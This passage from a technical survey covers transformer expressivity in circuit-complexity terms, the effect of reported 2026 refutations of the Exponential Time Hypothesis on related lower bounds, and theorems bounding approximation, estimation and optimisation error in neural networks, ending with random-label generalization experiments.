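If a transformer stores each number in a constant number of bits, its sums no longer require an exact count, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report several proofs that it stays within AC0. Transformers with hard attention that copies from a single position also stay within AC0.

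These results bound how the required resources grow with input length. At any fixed length, a large enough circuit or network can store every answer in a table, so the results don't rule out any task on sequences of at most, say, 256,000 tokens.

### Tasks thought to lie outside TC0

Suppose someone gives n instructions for rearranging five cups in a row, and the task is to find the final order. Each instruction is a permutation, so a circuit can compose neighbouring permutations in pairs, then compose the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about log₂ n rounds. The task is therefore in *NC1*, the class of tasks that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs each and depth proportional to log n.

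David Barrington proved in the 1980s that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any task in NC1. TC0 is contained in NC1, so TC0 circuits can perform the cup task with five cups only if the two classes are equal, though they can perform it with four.

Most theorists expect that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody has proved it. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that it was open whether TC0 equals P, the class of tasks that a computer can perform in polynomial time. P contains NC1, so a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would have settled that question too. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that an internal OpenAI model had produced by October 7, lists 40 groups of papers in theoretical computer science, and none is about this separation. The claim that one-pass transformers with logarithmic precision cannot track permutations therefore depends on the unproved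 assumption that TC0 ≠ NC1. An unconditional proof would be just as hard to find. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu showed in 2024 that proving limits on transformers in which every position can attend to every other would also prove new limits on a type of constant-depth circuit that current techniques cannot handle.

Proving that a task lies outside a circuit class usually shows only that every predictor in the class fails on some inputs, which could be so rare that its risk is almost zero. The cup task is different, because any sequence can be converted into a random one. Given permutations $g_1,\dots,g_n$, draw random permutations $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and replace $g_1$ with $g_1r_1$ and every later $g_i$ with $r_{i-1}^{-1}g_ir_i$. The new sequence is uniformly random, but each $r_i$ before the last cancels with the $r_i^{-1}$ after it, so the composition is the original one followed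 by $r_n$, which can be undone by applying $r_n^{-1}$.

If a one-pass transformer with logarithmic precision were right on 51% of random sequences at every length, running it on many randomized copies of any sequence and taking the most common answer would give the right result for that sequence. Constant-depth circuits with majority gates (TC0) could carry out this whole procedure. This is impossible if TC0 ≠ NC1 (in the version that allows any choice of circuit for each length), so under that assumption each such transformer gets at least 49% of random sequences wrong at arbitrarily large lengths. The Bayes risk of the task is zero, so all of this error is excess risk.

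### Parity is not one of these tasks

In a 2020 paper, Michael Hahn proved that transformers can't compute parity if they use hard attention that copies from a single position. For softmax attention, he proved a weaker result. Under assumptions on how sharply the network's layers can respond, flipping one bit changes the output less and less as the sequence grows, so the probability that the network assigns to its answer approaches 1/2, though the answer can still be right. The broader claim that transformers can't compute parity is common and usually goes back to this paper.

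In 2022, Chiang and Cholak constructed a transformer with two attention layers that computes parity. Its input has n positions, numbered 0 to n − 1, with a start marker at position 0 and bits elsewhere. The encoding of position i includes i/n and whether i is even. Let k be the number of 1s.

- The first attention layer averages the bits with equal weights, so every position receives k/n. It also averages a mark on the start position, which gives 1/n.
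- At each position, a few ReLU units compute a hat function of k/n − i/n that equals 1/n if i = k and 0 at all other positions. Further units make the result negative if i is odd.
- The second attention layer averages these numbers. All but one are zero, so the result is 1/n² if k is even and −1/n² if k is odd.

The sign of the network's output gives the parity at every length. The margin is 1/n² for n tokens, or one millionth for 1,000 tokens. Representing it takes about 2 log₂ n bits, which logarithmic precision allows. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector, can enlarge the margin so that the network also gives the correct answer a high probability.

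A transformer with a constant number of bits of precision cannot compute parity, because it can compute only functions in AC0, and parity is not in AC0. For example, a half-precision transformer that adds its attention terms from left to right fails to keep an exact count in long runs of identical tokens. Experiments address the separate question of whether gradient descent finds weights that compute parity.

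### What reading back its own output adds

A language model generates text one token at a time by running the transformer on the sequence so far, appending the resulting token, and repeating. In a chain of thought, it writes intermediate tokens before the answer. Each new token passes through all L layers and can depend on the tokens before it, so T tokens allow computations up to about LT layers deep.

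For the cup task, the transformer can write down the order of the cups after each instruction. Each step then only has to combine the previous order with the next instruction, which a small lookup table can do. The n sequential steps provide the depth that a single pass lacks.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers with polynomially many tokens, logarithmic precision, and hard attention that averages over tied positions can perform exactly the tasks in P. To show that they can perform every task in P, the proof simulates a *Turing machine*, a simple model of a computer with a finite list of states and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Each token records the machine's new state after one step, the symbol it wrote, and whether the head moved left or right. To produce the next token, the transformer needs the symbol under the head. Attention adds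 up the earlier moves to find the head's position, finds the latest step at which the head was in the same place, and copies the symbol written there. Transformers can't perform tasks outside P under these conditions because an ordinary computer can compute each token in polynomial time, and polynomially many tokens still take polynomial time.

The gain depends on how many tokens the transformer writes. With a number of tokens proportional to log n, the transformer remains in TC0. Such a short text has only polynomially many possible versions, so a circuit can check them all in parallel and select the one in which every token is what the transformer would write after the preceding tokens. With a number of tokens proportional to n, the transformer can compute every function that takes linear time and none that requires more than quadratic time. With no limit on the number of tokens, it can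 simulate any Turing machine.

Chain of thought does not enlarge the class under every set of assumptions. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies the original transformer design, in which one network reads the input and another writes the output. Such a transformer cannot recognise anything new by reading back its output if it uses fixed-precision floating-point numbers, softmax attention and no positional encodings. Its answer depends only on how often each token occurs in the input, and only up to some maximum count, because long sums of rounded numbers stop changing. It can check whether the input contains exactly five copies of a token, but not whether one token is more common than another. If its output never ends, the output eventually repeats a loop in which no token occurs twice. The transformer cannot simulate a Turing machine in the way described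 above, because it cannot keep track of a head that moves arbitrarily far.

### Blank tokens and repeated layers

A transformer can also do extra computation without writing meaningful text. *Padding* appends blank tokens to the input, and *pause tokens* serve the same purpose. The transformer processes all blank tokens at once, so they add parallel computation but not depth.

The extra work matters because attention compares about n² pairs of positions, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ gates or more. A fixed transformer without padding therefore makes too few comparisons to imitate the circuit directly. Svete and colleagues prove that with polynomially many blank tokens, transformers have exactly the power of AC0 at constant precision and of TC0 at logarithmic precision. This holds for both softmax attention and hard attention that averages over ties. Once precision is logarithmic, neither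 wider vectors nor more digits add power.

These theorems allow a different transformer for each input length, but a program with very little memory must be able to construct each one. Without this requirement, the weights for length n could store the answer to an arbitrary yes-or-no question, such as whether the n-th computer program ever halts, and the transformers together could solve problems that no computer program can.

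Padding alone does not let a transformer solve the cup task unless TC0 = NC1. *Looped* transformers add depth by applying the same block of layers repeatedly. If the number of repetitions is proportional to log n, a padded transformer with logarithmic precision has the power of *TC1*, which allows polynomially many gates, including majority gates, and depth proportional to log n. TC1 contains NC1. A looped transformer can compose the permutations in pairs, one round per repetition, while its number of weights stays the same. Constant precision is also enough if the vectors are wide enough to distinguish the positions. Repeating the block (log n)² or (log n)³ times gives still larger classes.

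| Setting | What transformers can compute | Parity | Composing permutations of five objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, constant precision | Within AC0 | No | No |
| One pass, logarithmic precision | Within TC0 | Yes | Only if TC0 = NC1 |
| The same with polynomially many blank tokens | Exactly TC0 | Yes | Only if TC0 = NC1 |
| Blank tokens and about log n repetitions of the layers | Exactly TC1 | Yes | Yes |
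| Chain of thought of about log n tokens | Within TC0 | Yes | Only if TC0 = NC1 |
| Chain of thought of polynomial length | Exactly P | Yes | Yes |

The "no" for permutations in the top row is unconditional. Parity is a special case of the cup task, in which each 1 swaps the same two cups and each 0 leaves them alone.

### Limits that depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Other limits concern running time, and many assume hypotheses about the problem *k-SAT*. Its input is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₄ or x₇", each with k variables or negated variables, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the n variables satisfies every clause. Under the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some c > 0. Under its strong form, *SETH*, for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps,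 so for large k no algorithm does much better than trying all $2^n$ assignments.

Both hypotheses are false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by Lance Fortnow, reports that OpenAI announced a proof in late October 2026. For any fixed k, its algorithm runs in

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, times a polynomial in the size of the formula. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered and which has a machine-checked proof. The advantage over trying every assignment appears very slowly. With a million variables and logarithms to base 2, log log n/√(log n) is still about 0.97, before any constant factor.

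One limit on chain of thought depends on the hypothesis that 3-SAT takes $2^{cn}$ steps. If it does, any transformer that solves 3-SAT by chain of thought needs exponentially many tokens, because a computer can simulate the writing of T tokens in time polynomial in T. If the hypothesis is false, a number of tokens that grows more slowly than any exponential is enough in principle. The TC0 results do not use such hypotheses.

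The refutation also affects a claimed gap between attention and faster architectures. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so its running time grows with the square of the sequence length. Faster replacements have been proposed, such as the near-linear model Mamba. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, Alman and Yu (2024) argue that every such replacement must fail at some tasks that transformers can perform. They consider the problem of finding the least similar or most similar pair among n documents, each represented by a vector of 0s and 1s that records which keywords it contains. Assuming SETH, they prove that no algorithm solves this problem in time $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ for any fixed ε > 0. They also prove that one attention unit, with small networks before and after it, can decide whether some pair's similarity is above or below a given threshold.

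Since SETH is false, this proof no longer establishes a gap, but the gap can be proved from a weaker assumption, the orthogonal-vectors conjecture. The *orthogonal-vectors problem* is to decide whether a set of n vectors of 0s and 1s contains two with no 1 in the same place. The conjecture is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in time $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ on vectors of length c log n.

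Alman and Yu prove that one attention unit solves this problem too. It could give each pair the score −B(u · v) for a large number B, and add a dummy vector whose score is always −B/2. If u has an orthogonal partner, that partner scores 0 and the dummy gets almost no weight. If not, every real vector scores −B or less and the dummy gets nearly all the weight. With B = 4 ln n, the dummy's weight is at most 1/n² if a partner exists and at least about 1 − 1/n otherwise. The network after the attention layer only has to tell the two cases apart.

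The orthogonal-vectors conjecture also implies that no algorithm can find the least similar pair of documents in less than quadratic time, because checking whether that pair shares a keyword would then solve orthogonal vectors just as fast. So if the conjecture is true, sub-quadratic models fail at tasks that one attention unit performs. This limit applies to a model's total running time, so it does not exclude a near-linear model that takes quadratic time by writing on the order of n² tokens before answering.

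### The orthogonal-vectors conjecture after SETH

Until October, the main support for the orthogonal-vectors conjecture was that SETH implies it. The implication comes from splitting the variables of a formula into two halves. Each assignment to one half becomes a vector with one entry per clause, which is 1 if that half assignment fails to satisfy the clause. Two vectors from different halves are orthogonal exactly when no clause is left unsatisfied by both half assignments, which means that together they satisfy the whole formula. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) gives this small example:

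$$(x_1\lor y_1)\land(\lnot x_1\lor y_2)\land(x_2\lor\lnot y_1)$$

Setting x₁ false and x₂ true leaves only the first clause unsatisfied, which gives the vector (1, 0, 0). Setting y₁ true and y₂ false gives (0, 1, 1). The two vectors are orthogonal, so the two assignments together satisfy the formula.

There are $2^{n/2}$ vectors for each half, so an algorithm that beats quadratic time on them would beat $2^n$ on the formula. But a fast algorithm for k-SAT does not yield one for orthogonal vectors, because an arbitrary set of vectors need not come from a formula with few variables. In November 2026, Chukhin described the conjecture as open, and the new algorithms for k-SAT are not known to refute it. The best known algorithm for vectors of length c log n takes time $n^{2-1/O(\log c)}$, which approaches n² as c grows.

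Chukhin also proves the conjecture for constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. At any fixed depth, such circuits need at least $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ gates when the vectors' length is a large enough power of log n. The proof doesn't cover general algorithms, which are much more powerful than these circuits.

Other results have also weakened the case for the conjecture. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refutes another assumption that supported the hardness of orthogonal vectors, in this case for longer vectors. The hypothesis was that, in networks whose links join three or more points at a time, the fastest way to find k mutually connected points is essentially to try every set of k. Fischer's method is algebraic, as were the algorithms that refuted two other hardness conjectures and the Exponential Time Hypothesis within the same few weeks. *Quadratic-Time Barriers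 from Self-Referential SAT* proposes a replacement hypothesis about special formulas that would imply orthogonal vectors is still hard, but it is new and has had little testing. The claimed gap between attention and its faster alternatives now depends on a conjecture that nobody has refuted but that has lost its main supporting evidence.

*Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that softmax attention can be computed in less than quadratic time when the queries and keys have a fixed, small number of coordinates. For n queries and n keys, the paper's algorithm takes nearly linear time with two or three coordinates, and its time grows like $n^{4/3}$ with four or five. The exponent approaches 2 as the number of coordinates increases. If the orthogonal-vectors conjecture holds, quadratic time is unavoidable when the number of coordinates grows with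 n, however slowly.

### The argument that a model cannot exceed the cost of its own attention

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue for a much broader limit. A transformer with vectors of length d takes about N²d steps on a prompt of N tokens, regardless of the task. They found that one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, performs 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on any 17-token prompt. They reason that if a task needs more steps than the model performs, the model can answer correctly only by accident. According to their theorem, a language model will unavoidably hallucinate if its prompt of length N contains a task of complexity n³ or more, where n < N. For the proof, they cite Hartmanis and Stearns's time-hierarchy theorem, which implies that some yes-or-no questions solvable in cubic time cannot be solved in quadratic time.

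The argument holds for a single yes-or-no answer in one pass, where a transformer that performs N²d operations cannot decide every question that takes N³ steps. But the theorem as stated measures the task and the prompt in different units. One example given for it is multiplying two n × n matrices, which takes n³ multiplications by the usual method. The prompt has to contain both matrices, so N is at least 2n². For n = 100, the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens and attention compares at least 400 million pairs, while the usual method takes only a million multiplications. The minimum is also lower than n³, since *OpenAI Math Collection* includes an algorithm whose exponent is at most 9/4.

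The larger problem is that a language model runs the whole transformer again for every token, so an answer of T tokens gets about T times as much computation as a single pass. Another of the paper's examples is listing every string of length k over a set of tokens. The list grows exponentially with k, but so does the total computation used to write it, and each string is a simple change to the one before.

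Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought, escape the limit. They argue first that each step still uses no more computation than before, and a required step may itself be too complex. But polynomially long chains of thought capture all of P, because any polynomial-time computation breaks down into steps that one pass can perform. They also argue that models can generate too few tokens. This is a real constraint, and some tasks need exponentially many steps. For example, moving a tower of 20 discs in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. But the same constraint applies to any computer, and it depends on the number of tokens allowed rather than on how much computation attention performs.

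They also argue that if a task is too complex for one model, a second model cannot verify the first one's answer. Matrix multiplication is a counterexample. One can check whether C = AB by choosing a random vector x of 0s and 1s and comparing A(Bx) with Cx. This takes 3n² multiplications, and a wrong C passes at most half the time, so 20 repetitions miss an error less than once in a million. Their example of a hard check is confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. A classical method does this in about 4 × 10⁸ steps by finding the best route through each subset of cities, instead of comparing all 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. The number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of cities.

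Tool use weakens the argument further. A model that can run programs can multiply matrices or list the moves of a puzzle by writing a short program for a computer to run, and the program's length does not depend on the size of the matrices or the puzzle. The relevant hypothesis class then contains everything that the model and the computer can produce together. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one, and they mention combining models with more rigorous systems as a remedy.

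Tools also help with execution errors, which the complexity argument leaves out. A transformer that errs once in 10,000 steps on average has a chance of about $e^{-100}$ of completing a million steps without a mistake, even though some setting of its weights would perform every step correctly.

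## Proofs that bound all three errors together

Approximation rates assume the best possible weights. To bound the risk of a trained network, a proof must control the approximation, estimation and optimisation errors of the same class at the same time. Most proofs bound the first two and assume perfect training. A few also analyse the training algorithm, but they require very wide networks.

### The best size for a given sample

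Suppose that y equals f*(x) plus noise, that x has d coordinates between 0 and 1, and that the Bayes predictor f* has bounded derivatives up to order β. A network with W parameters can approximate every such f* with an average squared error of about W^(−2β/d). Fitting W parameters to n noisy examples adds an estimation error of about W/n, just as a polynomial's estimation error grew with its number of coefficients. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess risk is

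$$W^{-2\beta/d}+\frac{W}{n}$$

The two terms are equal when W is $n^{d/(2\beta+d)}$, and the excess risk is then about

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

With β = 2, d = 10 and a million examples, the sum is smallest at about 10,000 parameters:

| Parameters | Approximation | Estimation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.064 |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.110 |

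With ten million examples, the best size rises to about 52,000 parameters and the sum falls to 0.018. Ten times the data therefore divides the error by about 1.9, and dividing it by ten takes about 3,200 times the data. With 100 inputs instead of ten, ten times the data lowers the error by only about 8.5%.

The W/n term depends on the squared loss. A simpler argument bounds the largest gap between risk and empirical risk in the class, which is about √(W/n). This gives the slower rate $n^{-2\beta/(4\beta+d)}$, so ten times the data cuts the error in the example by a factor of only 1.7. The sharper argument uses the difference between a predictor's loss and the Bayes predictor's loss on the same example. If the predictor has excess risk r, this difference has mean r and variance at most a constant times r. Its average over the sample differs from r by about √(rW/n), so a predictor can do as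 well as the Bayes predictor on the sample only if r is at most about W/n. Jiao and colleagues give this proof for bounded noise and for networks whose outputs are cut off at a fixed size.

Extra depth does not improve the exponent. A very deep network with W weights can use bit extraction to approximate about as well as an ordinary one with W² weights. But the estimation error depends on the capacity of the class, which also grows like W² in such networks. Both terms then contain W² in place of W, so their smallest sum is the same.

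### Why no method does better on these targets

Charles Stone showed in 1982 that this is the best possible rate for targets with β bounded derivatives. The lower bound covers every learning method, not only networks. The proof reuses the bump targets behind the limits on network size, now with a bump about m^(−β) high in some of the m^d boxes and none in the others. Each box receives about n/m^d examples, so averaging within a box leaves noise with a variance of about m^d/n. A bump is detectable only if its squared height, m^(−2β), is larger than this variance. If m is a little above n^(1/(2β+d)), every method gets a fixed share of the boxes wrong on some target, and its average squared error is about m^(−2β), which matches the rate above.

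Jiao and colleagues point out that the lower bound assumes Gaussian noise and their upper bound assumes bounded noise, so the exponents match but the two theorems cover slightly different problems. The bound also concerns the hardest target in the family, and targets or inputs with more structure allow faster rates. For example, if inputs of 100 measurements lie on a smooth ten-dimensional surface, a ReLU network can learn at the rate for ten-dimensional inputs, though the constant factor may still depend on the number of measurements.

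### Small networks that samples cannot reveal

Even without noise, a learner may need far more examples than the size of the best network suggests. Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, study functions that networks approximate well and prove that no algorithm that uses only such a function's values at sample points can match the networks' approximation rates. The result covers stochastic gradient descent and its variants, as well as algorithms that choose their points at random. They also show that rates comparable to the limits they prove are achievable, at least in theory.

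A narrow spike illustrates the problem. With ten inputs, a network with 21 hidden units can compute a spike that is zero everywhere except near one point c:

$$\pm\tfrac18\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1-8\sum_{i=1}^{10}|x_i-c_i|\Big)$$

Cutting each axis into four gives 4^10 = 1,048,576 boxes, so a million samples leave at least one box empty. If c is the centre of that box, the upward and downward spikes both equal zero at every sample. Any function the algorithm returns is therefore wrong by at least 1/8 at c for one of the two spikes. Halving this error requires 8^10 boxes, and so about a thousand times as many samples, even though the network stays the same size.

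The shortfall is an estimation error because the samples do not contain the missing information, so unlimited computing time would not help. It is much smaller when measured by squared loss than by the largest error, because the spike covers less than a millionth of the inputs.

### Bounding the size of the weights

The W/n bound is useless for an overparameterised network. With ten million parameters and a million examples, it allows an estimation error of 10, even though always predicting the average may give a much smaller error. An alternative is to limit the size of the weights and let their number grow.

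One measure of a network's size is its *norm product*. To compute it, we add up the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights and constant, take the largest total in each layer (or 1 if that is larger), and multiply these numbers across the layers. The class contains all networks whose norm product is at most some limit K.

The estimation error then depends on the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the class can match pure noise. Give each example a random label of +1 or −1, and find the member of the class whose outputs correlate most strongly with these labels. In a network with one hidden layer whose output weights have absolute values adding up to K, the output is a weighted sum of the units. Its correlation with the labels is at most K times that of the best single unit, however many units there are. For networks with L layers of weights, Jiao and colleagues cite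 a bound of

$$\frac{2K\sqrt{L+2+\ln(d+1)}}{\sqrt n}$$

With K = 10, three layers, ten inputs and a million examples, this is about 0.054 at any width.

Limiting K also shrinks the class, so the network that approximates the target must have small weights. The sawtooth with 2^20 pieces needs only 40 units, but its slope is 2^20. The norm product is at least as large as the slope, so K must exceed a million, and the bound gives no useful guarantee unless there are more than 10^12 examples.

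For targets with β bounded derivatives, ReLU networks within the limit K can reach an error of about K^(−β/(d+1)) if they are wide enough. Squaring this error and balancing it against K/√n gives an excess risk of about $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d+1)}$. In the example with β = 2 and d = 10, ten times the data cuts the excess risk by a factor of 1.36, compared with 1.9 for the best network of limited size. Part of this gap comes from the cruder √n bound. According to Jiao and colleagues, Yang and Zhou recover the optimal exponent, up to logarithms, for networks with one hidden layer when β is below (d + 3)/2.

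Trained networks can have modest norms even without an imposed limit. Jiao and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers to solve a differential equation on a square. As the width rose from 16 to 512, the parameter count grew 785-fold, while the median norm product grew less than fourfold and the median error fell from 1.3% to 0.1%. But the theorem needs a limit that holds for every network in the class, which measurements after training do not provide.

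### Why these proofs assume perfect training

All the rates above describe the network that fits the sample best. The empirical risk of a network is not a convex function of its weights, so gradient descent can stop at a point where the slope is zero but the fit is still far from the best. Assuming the best fit makes it possible to treat the network purely as a class of functions, without analyzing the algorithm.

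Rödder, Hentschel and Engelke (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics*, make this choice explicitly for networks that learn from simulated data to estimate the parameters of a statistical model. They note that finding the exact best fit is usually infeasible, and also undesirable because it overfits. Practitioners instead stop training early or penalise large weights, so the term that the proof leaves out is typically negative. Chen, Guo and Shen (2026), in *Error Analysis of Neural-Network-Based Engression*, bound the error of networks that learn the whole distribution of outputs for each input. Their proof does not require the class to contain the target, and it includes the extra error from estimating the loss with random draws, but it still assumes an exact best fit.

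Imperfect training does little harm if its shortfall is known. Bottou and Bousquet show that if training returns a predictor whose empirical risk is within ρ of the lowest, the excess risk is at most a constant times

$$E_{app}+\frac{W}{n}\log\frac{n}{W}+\rho$$

where $E_{app}$ is the approximation error. They derive this for classes that are linear in their W parameters. With a convex loss, standard optimisation theory then gives the number of steps needed to make ρ small. For a network, proving that ρ is small is the main difficulty.

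### How hard it is to find the best fit

If certain widely believed assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm finds the best weights for every data set. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest gave the classic result in *Training a 3-node neural network is NP-complete*. Their network has two hidden units and one output unit, each of which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Deciding whether any weights fit a set of examples perfectly is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P = NP. But for a single threshold unit, linear programming solves the same problem quickly.

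A ReLU network with one hidden layer can be trained exactly by brute force. Each unit is zero on some examples and linear on the rest, and with d inputs it can split n examples this way in at most about n^d ways. Once every unit's split is fixed, the remaining fitting problem is convex. With k units there are about n^(dk) such problems to solve, or about 10^30 for 1,000 examples, ten inputs and a single unit. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier, 2021) proves that known brute-force methods are essentially optimal if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, so faster exact algorithms may exist, though neither refutation supplies one.

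They also prove that training is *W[1]-hard* in d, which is evidence that the exponent of n in the running time has to grow with the number of inputs. This result rests on a weaker assumption, that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are not equal. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies this assumption, so the refutations remove one argument for it without disproving it.

Other hardness results do not rely on the hypothesis. Froese and Hertrich prove in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) that training networks with one hidden layer is NP-hard even when inputs have only two dimensions. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) shows that training is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The best weights can be irrational even when all the data are rational.

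These theorems concern the hardest data sets and networks with a limited number of units, and adding units can make the problem easy. If no two examples have the same input, there is a direction along which all n of them have different positions. A network with one hidden layer of n ReLU units can then fit every example by joining them with straight lines along that direction, and computing its weights takes little more than sorting the examples by position. The proofs that include training rely on extra units in this way, with far more than the target requires.

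### Very wide networks with fixed features

With suitable scaling and random starting weights θ₀, gradient descent barely changes the individual weights of a very wide network. The network then stays close to its linear approximation around the start:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+(\theta-\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$$

This is the *neural tangent kernel* regime. The gradient on the right is a list of features of x fixed by the random initialization, and training only adjusts their weights. Under squared loss, finding the best weights is a convex problem.

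The proof that training succeeds uses an n × n matrix whose entry for two examples is the inner product of their gradients. If the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix stays above a fixed positive number throughout training, each sufficiently small step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining training error, so the optimisation error on the sample shrinks geometrically.

The network has to be wide enough that the matrix hardly changes during training. An early proof, by Simon Du and colleagues in 2018, required a width that grows like n^6, where n is the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples that is 10^18, ignoring constants. Later proofs require less width.

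Fixing the features also raises the approximation error. Barron's theorem gives a mean squared error of order 1/N for N units that can adapt to the target. The same 1993 paper proves that with N fixed features and d inputs, the worst error over the same family of targets is at least of order N^(−2/d). With 100 inputs, using a hundred times as many fixed features lowers that bound by only about 9%. A guarantee that assumes fixed features therefore applies to a weaker class than the one the architecture defines.

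Jiao and colleagues note that whether a network is in this regime depends on the scaling of its output as well as its width. The *mean-field* regime uses a different scaling, which lets the features of a wide network with one hidden layer change during training. Proofs in this regime track how the distribution of the network's weights changes. Whether training reaches the best fit depends on the starting distribution and other assumptions, so these proofs don't give a general bound on all three errors.

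### Many small networks side by side

Michael Kohler and collaborators have proved bounds that include the training algorithm for a special architecture, and Jiao and colleagues present one of these proofs in detail. The predictor is a weighted sum of m small ReLU networks that all read the same input:

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^m c_k\,\phi_k(x)$$

The outer weights $c_k$ start at zero and the inner weights of the subnetworks start at random. *Projected gradient descent* then adjusts all of them. After each step, it moves the inner weights back if they are more than 1 away from their starting point, and it keeps the sum of the outer weights' absolute values below a limit. The learner keeps the network with the lowest empirical risk from the run.

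The proof does not compare this network with the best fit to the sample, which nobody knows how to compute. It uses a network $\bar f$ built from an approximation theorem, with one subnetwork for each box of inputs and each term of the polynomial on that box. Writing $\hat R$ for the empirical risk,

$$R(f)-R(f^*)\le [R(\bar f)-R(f^*)]+[\hat R(f)-\hat R(\bar f)]+2\sup_g|R(g)-\hat R(g)|$$

where g ranges over the class. The middle bracket takes the place of the optimisation error and is never larger than the gap in empirical risk between f and the best fit. Bounding it takes three steps:

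1. If m is large enough, some of the random subnetworks start very close to each subnetwork in $\bar f$. Choosing the right outer weights would then give a good predictor without any change to the inner weights.
2. For fixed inner weights, the empirical risk is a convex function of the outer weights, so gradient descent finds outer weights that do almost as well.
3. The inner weights do move during training, but the projection limits how far. The proof also spreads each outer weight of $\bar f$ over many near-identical copies, which makes the effect of this movement small.

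Limiting the outer weights keeps the estimation error from growing with m, because a weighted sum of units then cannot match random labels much better than its best unit.

The resulting excess risk is about $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, times a power of log n. The exponent is half the optimal one because the proof uses the cruder √n bound on the estimation error. With β = 2 and d = 10, ten times as much data reduces the excess risk by a factor of about 1.4, ignoring the logarithms.

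The required width is enormous because a random start has to get every weight of a subnetwork nearly right at once. If 20 weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the probability that they all land within 0.1 of given targets is about 10^(−20). The subnetworks in the theorem also get deeper as n grows, so the number of subnetworks, m, must exceed $n^{c(\log n+1)}$ for some constant c, which grows faster than any fixed power of n. Training takes m²n² steps. If c were 1, a sample of 1,000 examples would need more than 10^23 subnetworks and 10^53 steps. For β = 2 and d = 10, the theorem makes each subnetwork about five trillion units wide.

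The bound would also be no worse if the inner weights never changed. Like neural tangent kernel analysis, it shows that training can succeed without learning new features, but it does not explain what a network gains by learning them.

Some versions are less demanding. Jiao and colleagues report that for β of at least 1/2, Kohler and collaborators came arbitrarily close to the optimal exponent using subnetworks of S-shaped units and ordinary gradient descent without projection. A related theorem for solving differential equations uses subnetworks of fixed size, so the number of subnetworks and steps grows only as a power of the required accuracy, though the exponent is large. None of these proofs covers standard fully connected or convolutional networks trained by stochastic gradient descent.

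In small experiments, networks far narrower than the proof requires still trained accurately. Jiao and colleagues trained between 8 and 512 parallel subnetworks, each with two hidden layers of four units, on a differential equation in one variable, using 40,000 steps of gradient descent without projection. The median error fell from 4.3% with 8 subnetworks to 0.11% with 512, and the inner weights moved less as the number of subnetworks grew. Because the problem was one-dimensional and free of noise, these runs do not test the rate in the theorem.

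## Experiments with networks that can fit any labels

Proofs that bound the estimation error restrict the hypothesis class by limiting either the number of parameters or the size of the weights. In practice, people train image classifiers from hypothesis classes rich enough to fit any labels on the training images, and these classifiers still predict well on new images.

### Training on random labels

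In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard networks on two versions of the same images, one with the correct labels and one with every label replaced by a random one, so that nothing in an image could predict its label. The networks fitted almost all of the random labels, using the same learning rates and taking only a small constant factor longer to train. The researchers had expected training on the random labels to fail or slow down a great deal.

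The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. The other two are fully connected networks. All four reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
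|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of random labels on ImageNet, a set of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted CIFAR-10 when Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels or replaced the images with random noise. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the training data, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

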